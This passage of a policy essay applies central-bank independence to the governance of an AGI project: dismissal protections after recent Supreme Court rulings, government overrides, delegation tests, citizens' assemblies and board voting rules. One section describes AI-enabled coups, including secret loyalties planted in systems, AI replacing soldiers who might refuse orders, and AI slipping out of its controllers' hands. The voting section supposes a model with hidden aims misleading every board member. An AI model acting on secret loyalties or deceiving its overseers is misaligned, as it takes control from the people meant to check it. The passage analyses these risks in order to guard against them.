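Roberts began his history of central banking with the Revolutionary War. The Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for it that its currency became almost worthless, and George Washington feared a mutiny. Congress responded by creating the Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private stockholders. The First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, had similar independence. The president could appoint and remove only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the Fed continues this tradition and that its governors' protection from dismissal is therefore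 constitutional.

War can also be a reason to protect board members from dismissal. A government that may need to borrow again next year has an interest in keeping its currency sound, even if printing money would help this year. An army has a similar interest in an AGI board that will tell it when a system is too unreliable to use. But the government has to value that advice before the board tells it something it dislikes.

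The immediate ground for the ruling was that Trump had not given Cook the notice and the chance to respond that the law required. At minimum, she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so, though the exchange could be in writing. The court did not decide whether mortgage fraud would be sufficient cause to dismiss her, and it left Trump free to try again.

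Roberts wrote in a footnote that, in upholding the Fed with its existing powers, the court was not suggesting that Congress could give it new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", or only loosely connected to it. Congress therefore probably could not put an AGI board inside the Fed and expect its members to have the governors' protection from dismissal, although the footnote does not quite ban this.

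Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in Slaughter's case, dissented in Cook's. She pointed out that the first ruling laid down a categorical rule that an agency exercises executive power, and the president must control it, if it carries out an act of Congress against private parties. She asked how history could support both this rule and an exception to it, whether all the Fed's existing powers were related closely enough to monetary policy to fall under the exception, and whether other agencies might also qualify. Justice Clarence Thomas added that the early banks did not set monetary policy, regulate other banks or lend to them as a last resort.

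Their objections are hard to answer, because the Fed does regulate private banks. Kavanaugh's defence rested partly on the practical concern that leaving the Fed's status uncertain could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. That is a good reason not to disturb an institution markets already depend on, but it offers little support for protecting the members of a new AGI board, since nobody relies on it yet.

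### Cook's case since the ruling

Trump tried again in August 2026, when the White House told Cook that he was considering removing her and gave her 21 days to respond, as Fox Business' *Trump considering renewing push to fire Lisa Cook from Federal Reserve Board* reports. On 7 October he set up a committee of inquiry to advise him on whether there was cause. All three members hold posts in his administration, including Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser. There was a precedent in Roberts' opinion, which mentions that President Taft convened such a committee before dismissing two officials.

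The committee first planned a closed hearing for early November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. The hearing was then moved to 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Cook declined on 17 November to attend, although the White House had warned that the committee might hold her absence against her. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. If Trump dismisses her again, the courts may have to decide what the substantial threshold means.

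The protection had some practical value in the meantime. The Straits Times reports that the Fed raised interest rates in September 2026, although Trump wanted them lower, and that Cook has always voted with the majority. She might have voted the same way without protection, but she was still able to vote more than a year after Trump first tried to remove her.

Slaughter, by contrast, was out of office while her case continued, because the Supreme Court had blocked the order reinstating her. For an AGI board, whether a member stays in office during the case might matter more than the final judgment. Several new models could appear during a year of litigation, and a dismissed member who won back pay at the end would have had no say over any of them. A president might also base a dismissal on classified evidence, which would make the right to an explanation much harder to enforce.

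### Government, private and international boards

Members of the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed for a government project would have little protection from dismissal after Slaughter. If the board gave orders to private companies, the rule that Barrett described would clearly apply. If it ran a government programme, the president could also claim authority over military uses as commander-in-chief. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites as a precedent for binding powers, are no safer. Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

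The court did not decide whether Congress may protect from dismissal the judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, or officials whose functions have traditionally lain outside the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service notes that the justices might look for parallels from the time of the Founders. AGI has no obvious one. Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, in a passage that Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes. Congress could therefore have its own AGI inspectors, much as it has its own auditors. The inspectors could tell Congress that a training run was dangerous, but they probably could not order the project to stop it.

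Congress might also protect staff below the board from dismissal. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service* (2026) suggests that some junior officers, such as the judges who hear cases inside agencies, may keep their protection because their superiors answer to the president. If the courts extended this reasoning to technical staff, a project's testers could be harder to dismiss than its board. That would resemble Caputo's design, in which protected safety teams investigate and advise but someone else decides. But the president could still replace the board that received their advice.

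The president does not appoint the directors of a private company and cannot dismiss them, but he can put pressure on the company. In February 2026 Anthropic refused some of the Defense Department's contract terms. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes how the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation the government normally uses for foreign entities. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. A federal court blocked these measures. Neither they nor the June order that suspended two of Anthropic's models removed any of its directors.

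A contract could set fixed terms for a project's directors and require a formal process before the government ended the agreement. But federal contracts normally let the government cancel when it judges that doing so is in its interest. If the company depended on public money and computing power, the threat of cancellation might put as much pressure on directors as the threat of dismissal. Shareholders can also replace private directors, so protecting directors from the president does not make them independent of shareholders who want the project to move faster.

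An international body could offer board members stronger protection, because no single government would own it. The euro area provides an example. In 2018 Latvia barred the governor of its central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties during a corruption investigation. He also sat on the ECB's main decision-making body, and in 2019 the European Court of Justice annulled the ban because Latvia had not produced enough evidence against him. A Latvian court convicted him of bribery in 2023. Outside judges can stop a government from using an accusation alone to remove an inconvenient official, but they may also keep a guilty one in place.

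The members of Forethought's international board would represent their governments, which could presumably recall them. A treaty could instead give them fixed terms and let only a joint court remove them. A powerful government could still cripple the board by refusing to fill vacancies. The United States did this to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which from December 2019 had too few members to hear new cases. If the data centres were on American soil, the US government would also have more direct ways to obstruct the board.

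### Auditors and regulators outside government

In response to Slaughter, Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposes moving some oversight to third parties. Private auditors would test AI systems or check companies' safety claims, and a federal agency would oversee the auditors. The president could not fire an auditor's chief executive, and long licences would give officials fewer occasions to interfere. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers.

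Auditors can be just as compromised as officials. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and other researchers found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected systematically under-reported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. A dominant AGI project would make this remedy both more important and harder to arrange. An auditor that fell out with one factory could work for another, but there would be only one AGI project to audit. A public fund could pay several audit firms, even in years when the project did not hire them.

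Wilf-Townsend would also leave national security reviews to the executive branch, because he thinks handing them to private firms would be unwise. That is reasonable for a market with many products, most of which have little to do with defence. But almost every major decision about a dominant AGI project might count as a security matter. Auditors could then give the public an independent view of the evidence, if secrecy rules allowed it, but they would not protect the final decision from the president.

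*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) has a similar aim but focuses more on who writes the rules. It proposes a written standard for frontier companies and independent auditors to check compliance. The proposal is modeled on international accounting. Professional bodies set up a standards committee in 1973, and in 2001 it became independent of the industry that funded it. Its members gave up their jobs with firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of regulators has been able to veto appointments to the standards board but not the standards themselves. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use these standards.

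This arrangement protects rule-writers well because no single government can dismiss them. But it took decades to develop in accounting, where companies publish new accounts every year, so people can find mistakes and revise the rules. Good standards did not prevent the collapse of Enron, an American energy company whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress then created a public body to supervise auditors. A standard for AGI would also depend on safety tests that are still unreliable.

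Gadinis says the Treasury's plan for an AI version of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, would have the new body report to a Treasury official, whom the president could fire. The original FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose members would also be hard to protect from dismissal after Slaughter. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel one brokerage firm before the commission had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use government power without supervision. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, the new body's order to halt a training run might have to wait for review by an official whom the president could fire.

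On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, and the Associated Press reported that he described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord gives auditors a role, as Gadinis wanted, but doesn't protect them from the companies or the president. A company can stop cooperating, and Trump said he would choose the person who oversees the accord.

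### The case for the power to dismiss

Roberts argued in Slaughter's case that the president must be able to remove officials who use his power, because only then are they "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Texas Standard). Thomas went further in his dissent in Cook's case. He wrote that even if unaccountable experts would run the economy better, the Constitution's authors had chosen government by the people.

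The argument against protecting board members from dismissal is strongest for military decisions. Suppose a country is under attack and its AGI board refuses to let the armed forces use a defensive system. If the board is wrong, people may die because of a decision by unelected officials whom elected leaders cannot dismiss. Few democracies would accept this from a general, and expertise in AI safety does not give board members a better claim to decide how much risk a country should take in a war.

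The power to dismiss makes officials accountable to the public only if voters can find out how the president used it. If the project is secret, a president could replace a board that had found a system unsafe without telling the public about the finding. Voters also judge a president on the economy, taxes and much else in a single vote, so they might re-elect one whose AGI policy they disliked, and they have no chance to vote out a second-term president, who cannot run again.

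Congress might be able to require the president to publish each dismissal and give legislators the reasons in confidence, though a president may ignore such a rule. The law requires 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before the president removes an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside a department. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving that notice. A judge later found that this broke the law but did not reinstate them. Still, a public record of who was dismissed and how the board had voted beforehand would make it much harder for a president to overrule a warning and later deny having received it.

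## Override: whether elected government can take the power back

A government that dislikes an insulated board's decision may be able to set it aside without dismissing anyone, using a legal power called an override. The legislature that gave the board its independence can also change the law and take that independence back. Both powers exist in central banking, and a legislature could write both into the law for an AGI board. They would work only as long as the government was stronger than the project.

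### How independence can end

Congress created the Fed by an ordinary law in 1913 and could abolish it by another. The United States has ended two central banks before. The First Bank had a twenty-year charter, which Congress refused to renew in 1811 by a single vote in each chamber. Congress voted to renew the Second Bank's charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill in 1832 and the charter ran out four years later. The ECB's independence would be much harder to end, because it rests on a treaty that every member state would have to agree to change. An international AGI project might be just as hard to reform.

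Repeal is difficult in the United States too. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin lays out the votes an AI bill would need in the Congress elected in November 2026. It would need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 House members, so an override would also need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

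If a president controlled a dominant AGI project, Congress would need two-thirds majorities to take it away over the president's veto. If the project's charter had an expiry date, its authority would instead end unless Congress and the president both agreed to renew it. But a president could then alone end a project that was working well, as Jackson did with a bank that Congress wanted to keep.

### The Coyne affair and two override laws

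The Canadian government's power to override its central bank grew out of a dispute in which it had no such power. James Coyne, who became governor of the Bank of Canada in 1955, kept money tight while unemployment rose, and gave speeches criticising the country's economic policies. Ministers in John Diefenbaker's government had said that monetary policy was the Bank's responsibility, which spared them the blame for it but left them no clear way to change it. In May 1961 the finance minister, Donald Fleming, asked Coyne to resign. Coyne refused and made the dispute public. The government then introduced a bill declaring his post vacant, although his term had only months to run. The House of Commons passed the bill, but the Senate rejected it in July. Coyne, who felt the Senate had cleared his name, resigned at once.

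His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the stated understanding that the Bank would normally run monetary policy. If the Bank and the government could not agree, the government could direct the Bank and would be responsible for the result. Parliament wrote this arrangement into law in 1967. Carmichael, a columnist at The Logic, writes that the government and the Bank have had no serious fights since the clash.

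Britain's override power is narrower. From 1946 the Treasury could give the Bank of England directions in the public interest. The *Bank of England Act 1998* removed monetary policy from that general power, and section 19 gave the Treasury a reserve power over it instead. The table compares section 19 with section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act, as published by Justice Canada.

| | Canada | United Kingdom |
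|---|---|---|
| When the government may act | The finance minister and the Bank still disagree after consulting | The Treasury is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it |
| Whom it must consult | The governor | The governor |
| Who must approve | The cabinet, beforehand | Both Houses of Parliament, within 28 days |
| Form | A written directive in specific terms, for a stated period | A formal order |
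| Publication | Immediately in the official gazette, and to Parliament within 15 days | To Parliament, once the Treasury has made the order |
| When it ends | At the end of the stated period | After 28 days, unless both Houses have approved it |

Neither government has used its power. Tax Research UK's *Why the Bank of England's independence is just a charade* (2015) argues that the British power explains why the Bank always does what the Treasury wants. A threat can work without anyone carrying it out, and the Treasury itself judges whether circumstances are extreme enough to use the power. But the Bank raised its interest rate from 0.1% to 5.25% between December 2021 and August 2023, with an election approaching. That doesn't look like simple obedience, although ministers publicly supported the fight against inflation.

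### Why a public override protects both sides

Under either law, the government must publicly take responsibility for the order. A governor who comes under private pressure to cut rates can reply that the minister is free to issue a directive, and the minister must then decide whether the cut is worth defending in Parliament. The government also benefits, because it keeps the final say and a governor whose policy fails cannot blame secret instructions. Voters can tell who is responsible, which they could not in 1961.

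Even when a government can publicly override its central bank, politicians can still put pressure on the bank in other ways. Perspectives Journal's *Bank of Canada Independence Vs. Accountability* describes how Pierre Poilievre, then a candidate for the Conservative leadership, promised in 2022 to fire the Bank's governor over inflation. Attacking a governor may be easier for a politician than signing a directive and answering for its effects.

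Most of these conditions would suit an AGI project, because the government could publish the date of an order, whether it was to stop or go ahead, and when it would expire, without revealing technical secrets. The unpublished letter that restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 would not have met these conditions.

The British time limit would need changing for an AGI project. If Parliament rejects an order to cut interest rates 27 days after it was issued, the Bank can raise them again, but if it rejects an order to publish a model's weights that late, people will already have copies. An order to stop could take effect at once and lapse after 28 days, but an order to take an irreversible step should wait for the legislature to approve it.

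### Tucker's conditions for delegation

An override corrects one decision at a time. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) which tasks a democracy should give to insulated officials in the first place. He sets five conditions. Applied to an AGI board with authority over all six of the project's main decisions, they give these results:

| Condition | Monetary policy | AGI board | Result |
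|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature can state a goal and monitor it | Anyone can check inflation against a target | Nobody can measure "the benefit of all humanity", and there is no reliable way to forecast catastrophes | Fail |
| Public preferences are reasonably settled | Most people want low, stable inflation | Many people want safety rules, but there is no settled view of how much risk the benefits are worth | Unclear |
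| There is a real commitment problem | Politicians gain from breaking a promise of low inflation | Politicians may promise to stop and then carry on | Pass |
| The instruments should work | Interest rates affect inflation, though slowly | Refusing a training run works, but tests and containment may fail | Unclear |
| The agency makes no major choices about values or distribution | Rate changes have side effects on savers and borrowers | Alignment targets, military use and access are all such choices | Fail |

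A project meets the commitment condition mainly when it has a long lead, because its promise to stop does not restrain a close rival.

Opinion polls help a little with the second condition. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly while 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Most respondents favour caution, but we can't tell from these answers whether they would accept a one in a thousand chance of disaster in return for a cure for cancer. The polls also leave out people in other countries, who would bear the same risk.

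A supporter of a powerful board could object that the Fed became a respectable institution even though it would have failed Tucker's test for much of its history, since it had no public inflation target until 2012. The Fed made some of its worst mistakes in the early 1930s, when it let thousands of banks fail. The country survived them and was able to improve the Fed, but an AGI board might not have as long to learn.

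A narrower board that judged only whether the project had met the legislature's safety standards would do better on the test. Britain divides monetary policy in a similar way, with the Treasury restating the Bank of England's inflation target every year. The remaining weakness would be the safety tests used to judge whether the project had met the standards.

### Which tasks suit politicians

Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini divide the work by asking what motivates each kind of official. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians? Part I* (2007), a politician wants to be re-elected, so the politician cares whether results are good enough to win. A bureaucrat wants other experts to think highly of the bureaucrat's ability, so every improvement in results is worth something. In a simplified version of their model:

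result = ability + effort + luck

Let s be the standard deviation of ability among possible officials, and n the standard deviation of luck. If observers cannot see effort directly, one extra unit of it raises the experts' estimate of the bureaucrat's ability by:

s²/(s² + n²)

The same extra effort raises the politician's chance of re-election by about:

0.4/√(s² + n²)

The two values are in different units, so only the way each one changes is informative. If s and n are both 1, the bureaucrat's value is 0.50 and the politician's is 0.28. If s rises to 3, because the task demands an unusual talent and few people are known to have it, the bureaucrat's value rises to 0.90 and the politician's falls to 0.13. Alesina and Tabellini therefore favour bureaucrats for technical tasks of this kind.

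In a companion paper the next year, they add that bureaucrats are also better suited to decisions where politicians would be short-sighted or powerful interests have a lot at stake. Politicians are better suited where the public's wishes may change, or where a policy creates losers whom the government should compensate. This supports the same division of work as Tucker's conditions, and also gives politicians the task of compensating people who lose their jobs.

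The argument for experts depends on other experts being able to see and judge the results. If secrecy and slow feedback raised n to 5 while s stayed at 1, the bureaucrat's value would fall from 0.50 to 0.04 and the politician's from 0.28 to 0.08. Both would have much less reason to work hard, especially the bureaucrat. An insulated AGI board would therefore need outside experts who could read its evidence.

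### Landemore's citizens' assembly

Members of the public could decide some questions of value themselves. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang propose that a global citizens' assembly set the pace of frontier AI. Landemore is a Yale political theorist who wants randomly selected citizens to do much of the work of government, and Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. Their assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. In an earlier article for Democracy Without Borders, Landemore described a proposal she had made with the philosopher John Tasioulas for such an assembly to supplement or replace OpenAI's appointed board.

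Landemore and Tang argue that the race between countries resembles a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to cooperate alone. Suppose two countries each gain 10 if both develop AI slowly. A country that races gains 6 whatever the other does, and a country that goes slowly while the other races gains nothing. Going slowly is then the better choice if the other country is more than 60% likely to do the same. Evaluators inside the projects could raise that likelihood by checking what each side is doing, and an assembly trusted by all sides could vouch for their findings.

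The two authors doubt that evaluators working for AI companies could reassure a rival government. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raises a similar worry in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), noting that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate.

But if racing while the other country goes slowly is worth 12 instead of 6, a country would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Better information alone would not help. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, but their proposal depends on whether the US and Chinese governments believe that.

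Speed is another difficulty. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog post that favours assemblies, describes France's climate convention, in which 150 citizens met for seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. Those weekends were spread over about nine months, far longer than the usual gap between new frontier models, yet the post argues that panels can keep up with technology because they can reconvene quickly.

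In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore accepts that there may be no time for a full assembly first. She would begin with an online consultation, run through the big companies' AI models, that could produce draft principles within months. Live online discussions would follow, then national assemblies and a global one that could amend or replace the draft. The result would put reputational pressure on governments, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does, but no court could enforce it. Her fast version also depends on systems that AI companies control, so it would not yet have the independence that she and Tang want from the assembly.

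Critics of assemblies also question whether ordinary citizens know enough. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks they are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but not to diagnosing an urgent technical incident. Training can help somewhat. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would study AI for three months and then select three documents setting out how models should behave. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. Experts in government and industry would still have a good deal of influence, because they would compile the council's study material and the members would choose among texts written by others.

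The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* objects that Landemore's wider programme would take power from voters as well as politicians. If a citizen chosen by lottery makes a bad decision, voters cannot remove them, just as they cannot remove a Fed governor. A citizens' assembly therefore seems most useful for recommending, well in advance, how much risk a project may take. An elected legislature could then adopt or reject the recommendation and answer to voters for its choice.

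### When the government is no longer stronger

If a central bank governor ignored a lawful override, a court could order the bank to comply, and the police could enforce the order. The bank's staff would probably obey long before that. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain why a government might not be able to count on this with advanced AI. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as developing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

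Even a dictator today needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the state. If enough of them refuse an order, it fails. AI systems could do this work instead, which would remove the check in several ways:

- A leader could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally. A soldier might refuse to fire on a crowd, but a system trained to obey one person would not.
- Someone who helped build a system could give it a secret loyalty that its users would not notice. An army might then buy thousands of systems that would serve somebody else when the moment came.
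- A few officials or executives could have sole access to the most capable systems. They could use them to gain more power while everyone else relied on weaker ones.

In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson describes three ways plotters could seize power. They could turn the existing armed forces against the government, build their own force of AI-controlled weapons, or win office legally and then use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The last would be especially hard to stop with an override, because the government holding the override would be the one abusing its power.

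The American government was clearly stronger than the AI companies in 2026, as Anthropic's quick compliance with the June order showed. AI projects also depend on data centres, which are large, immobile and need electricity that a government could cut. Cutting the electricity works only if the government discovers the plot in time, the systems have not spread to computers it cannot find, and people will carry out the order. A government that relied on the project's own systems to defend its networks and guard its data centres could lose its advantage over the project without noticing.

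Davidson and colleagues recommend that projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. That would be hard with a dominant project, because any other supplier would have weaker systems. One partial remedy would be to give the legislature, the courts and outside auditors access to the same systems as the president and the project's leaders. This would spread the power to resist a coup, but also give more people a chance to steal or misuse the systems.

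A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that people who used AI to seize power might then lose it to the AI, because they would have to trust the systems with a great deal of power and could not easily use other people to control them.

### Whether insulation would help

Davidson and colleagues think the likeliest plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Suppose a president orders a project to train a system that will obey him even when he breaks the law. Board members he cannot dismiss or overrule could refuse, and by refusing they could alert Congress. Now suppose the chief executive and most of the board secretly want such a system for themselves. The same protections would make it harder for anyone to stop them. A legislature would have to design the board without knowing which danger it would face.

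The law could reduce both dangers by protecting the power to refuse more strongly than the power to act. For example, an insulated board could block a training run or a deployment without authority to command the systems or use them for its own purposes. The government could order the project to stop on its own, but would need the legislature's consent to overrule the board's refusal. This would be less useful in a war, when getting consent might take too long. It would also not stop engineers who already had access to the systems and ignored the law, so the project would still need technical controls and outside audits.

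A legislature would also have to remain able to take the power back. Parliament could retake control of interest rates in 2040 about as easily as it could today, because the Bank of England is not becoming more powerful than the state. An AGI project might be becoming more powerful, so its authority could expire before each large increase in capability rather than after a fixed term like the First Bank's twenty-year charter. The legislature would then have to decide whether to continue the project's authority while it could still enforce a refusal.

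## Voting rules and approval before the decision

If the results of a decision may come too late to discipline anyone, someone has to check the decision before it takes effect. Under a prior approval rule, a decision may not take effect until a named body agrees to it. Whether this makes a dominant AGI project safer depends on how many people must agree, where they get their information, and what happens if they do not answer.

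### Committees and individuals

Most central banks set interest rates by committee, and two well-known experiments suggest this is sensible. In *Are Two Heads Better than One? Monetary Policy by Committee* (2005), Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, and John Morgan put Princeton students in charge of a simulated economy for 20 quarters. Unemployment began at 5% and inflation at 2%. Players started each quarter with 100 points and lost 10 for every percentage point that either figure was above or below its starting level. At some point in the first ten quarters, government spending rose or fell without warning. Players had to spot the change in noisy data and adjust the interest rate, but they lost another 10 points each time they adjusted it.

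The students played alone and in groups of five, and groups scored roughly 3% to 4% higher. The groups did not wait for significantly more data before acting. Requiring a unanimous decision instead of a majority also made no significant difference.

Clare Lombardelli, James Proudman and James Talbot ran a similar game with 170 students at the London School of Economics for *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005). Committees of five again did better than individuals. Part of the improvement came from voting, which cancels out one member's wild choice. The researchers attributed the rest to members learning from one another's interest rate choices.

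In both experiments, the players played the game many times and saw new figures after every choice. An AGI board deciding whether to let a model lead AI research would get much less of this practice. The board should still benefit from extreme votes cancelling out, since that doesn't require feedback. It might gain less from members learning from one another, because nobody would know which member had usually been right.

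### Majority or unanimity

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of screening projects. In one, a project goes ahead only if two people approve it. In the other, a project that one person rejects can still be approved by another. Requiring both approvals stops more bad projects, but also more good ones. Sah and Stiglitz later extended the analysis to committees that require different numbers of votes to approve a project.

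Suppose an AGI board has seven members who judge each step independently. Each member approves 20% of unsafe steps and 80% of safe ones.

| Votes needed | Unsafe steps approved | Safe steps approved |
|---|---|---|
| One member decides alone | 20% | 80% |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 85.2% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.04% | 57.7% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.001% | 21.0% |

A majority vote approves fewer unsafe steps and blocks fewer safe ones than a single member deciding alone would. Requiring more votes than a majority prevents some unsafe steps but blocks many more safe ones.

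The best rule depends on how bad an unsafe step would be. Suppose, as in the earlier example of option value, that 90% of the steps the project proposes are safe and that a safe step yields 100. A simple majority of four votes out of seven is then best if an unsafe step does harm worth between 225 and 3,600. Five votes are best if the harm is above 3,600, six if it is above 57,600, and all seven only if it is above about 920,000. Unanimity is therefore worthwhile only if the harm is more than 9,000 times as large as the gain. People worried about human extinction may well believe it is, but few other dangers would justify requiring unanimity.

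These figures are for a single vote, but a project can usually ask again after a refusal. If approval required six votes and members judged the step afresh each time, 92% of safe steps and 0.1% of unsafe ones would be approved within three attempts. This would let through a smaller share of unsafe steps than a single majority vote, but would add some delay. Under majority rule, however, a project that submitted the same unsafe step ten times would have a 29% chance of getting it approved. The board should therefore refuse to vote again unless the project has changed something or has new evidence.

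A central bank has good reason to use majority voting, because if its committee cannot agree, the interest rate stays where it is, and that may be as harmful as changing it. An AGI project that does not deploy a new system usually faces the same risks as before, unless a rival is close behind. Its board can therefore reasonably require more votes to deploy a system than to hold it back, which would make little sense for interest rates.

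### Seven votes or one

The calculation fails if members make the same mistakes. Suppose that in three cases out of ten all seven rely on one staff report and vote as it recommends, and that the report is wrong 20% of the time. In the other cases they judge independently. Each member is still wrong 20% of the time, but under majority rule they now approve 8.3% of unsafe steps. Under unanimity they approve 6%, up from about one in 78,000. Adding members would not help much, because they would read the same report.

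Fed governors share a staff, but each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks employs its own economists, so its president can bring a different forecast to the meeting. At the Bank of England, the nine members of the rate-setting committee are each responsible for their own vote, and Mervyn King lost several votes as governor. An AGI board could similarly give some members their own testers and enough computing power to repeat the project's tests. That would give more people access to dangerous models, so the project would have to weigh the extra security risk.

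Members might also consult AI systems, but using different ones would offer less protection than it seems to. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Newer models may differ more or less than these. If the board relied on the project's own systems, a model with hidden aims could mislead all seven members in the same direction.

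Unanimity has another weakness, which Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Suppose a board member has evidence that a step is unsafe. Their vote matters only if the other six members approve. If everyone judged independently, those six approvals would outweigh the member's doubt. Starting from even odds, the odds that the step was safe would be 1,024 to 1, so the member might approve. But if everyone reasons this way, the approvals no longer reflect the members' evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that requiring a unanimous verdict can lead juries to convict innocent people more often than requiring only a majority.

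Blinder and Morgan's students did not have this problem, perhaps because they could talk and had no reason to hide their views. A board could reduce the danger by having each member write down a risk estimate before seeing the others'. A member who put the risk at 10% and then voted to approve would at least have to explain the change.

### Vetoes as bargaining power

Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto. Someone would have to win over all seven members to get a dangerous system approved, but only one to block a safe system. In the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign governments bribed deputies to do so. Poland abolished this veto in 1791, four years before its neighbours finished dividing up the country.

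A member might also use a veto to get something unrelated to safety. For example, a general could withhold approval of a medical system until the project agreed to do more military work. The US government's actions in June 2026 show how blocking can turn into bargaining. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, write that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next model that month, and the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. Anthropic offered earlier access to its models, which may have been a sensible safety measure, but outsiders could not tell what the government would have accepted or why.

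In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's proposed legislation would make the regulator holding the veto a single point of failure. He says that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules in their own favour. These are weak arguments for having no regulator, because the companies would then hold the same power themselves. They are better arguments for requiring several votes, published reasons and a way to appeal.

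### What happens if nobody answers

A legislature also has to decide whether a project may go ahead when the approving body does nothing. Congress has tried both rules for medicines. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she kept finding the application incomplete, and each new version restarted the 60 days. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

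Current proposals for AI differ on the same choice, although they can look alike. In the table, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Technical experts, under an act of Congress | A safety case at each checkpoint | The project waits |
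| Embedded evaluators | The company | What the evaluators see and report | Work continues |
| Amodei's blocking power | A government agency | Tests by the agency or a licensed third party | Work apparently continues |
| Amodei's waiting period | Nobody, unless an agency extends it | None required | Work resumes after 60 to 90 days |

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the strictest default. Her board would have to approve each new training run and each expansion of what a system may do. Technical teams would report to the board at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms, had grown by a set amount, or whenever a model showed a capability on a list. The level of danger that triggered a report would be well below the level that triggered a pause, so the board would hear of a problem before it had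 to stop the project. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.

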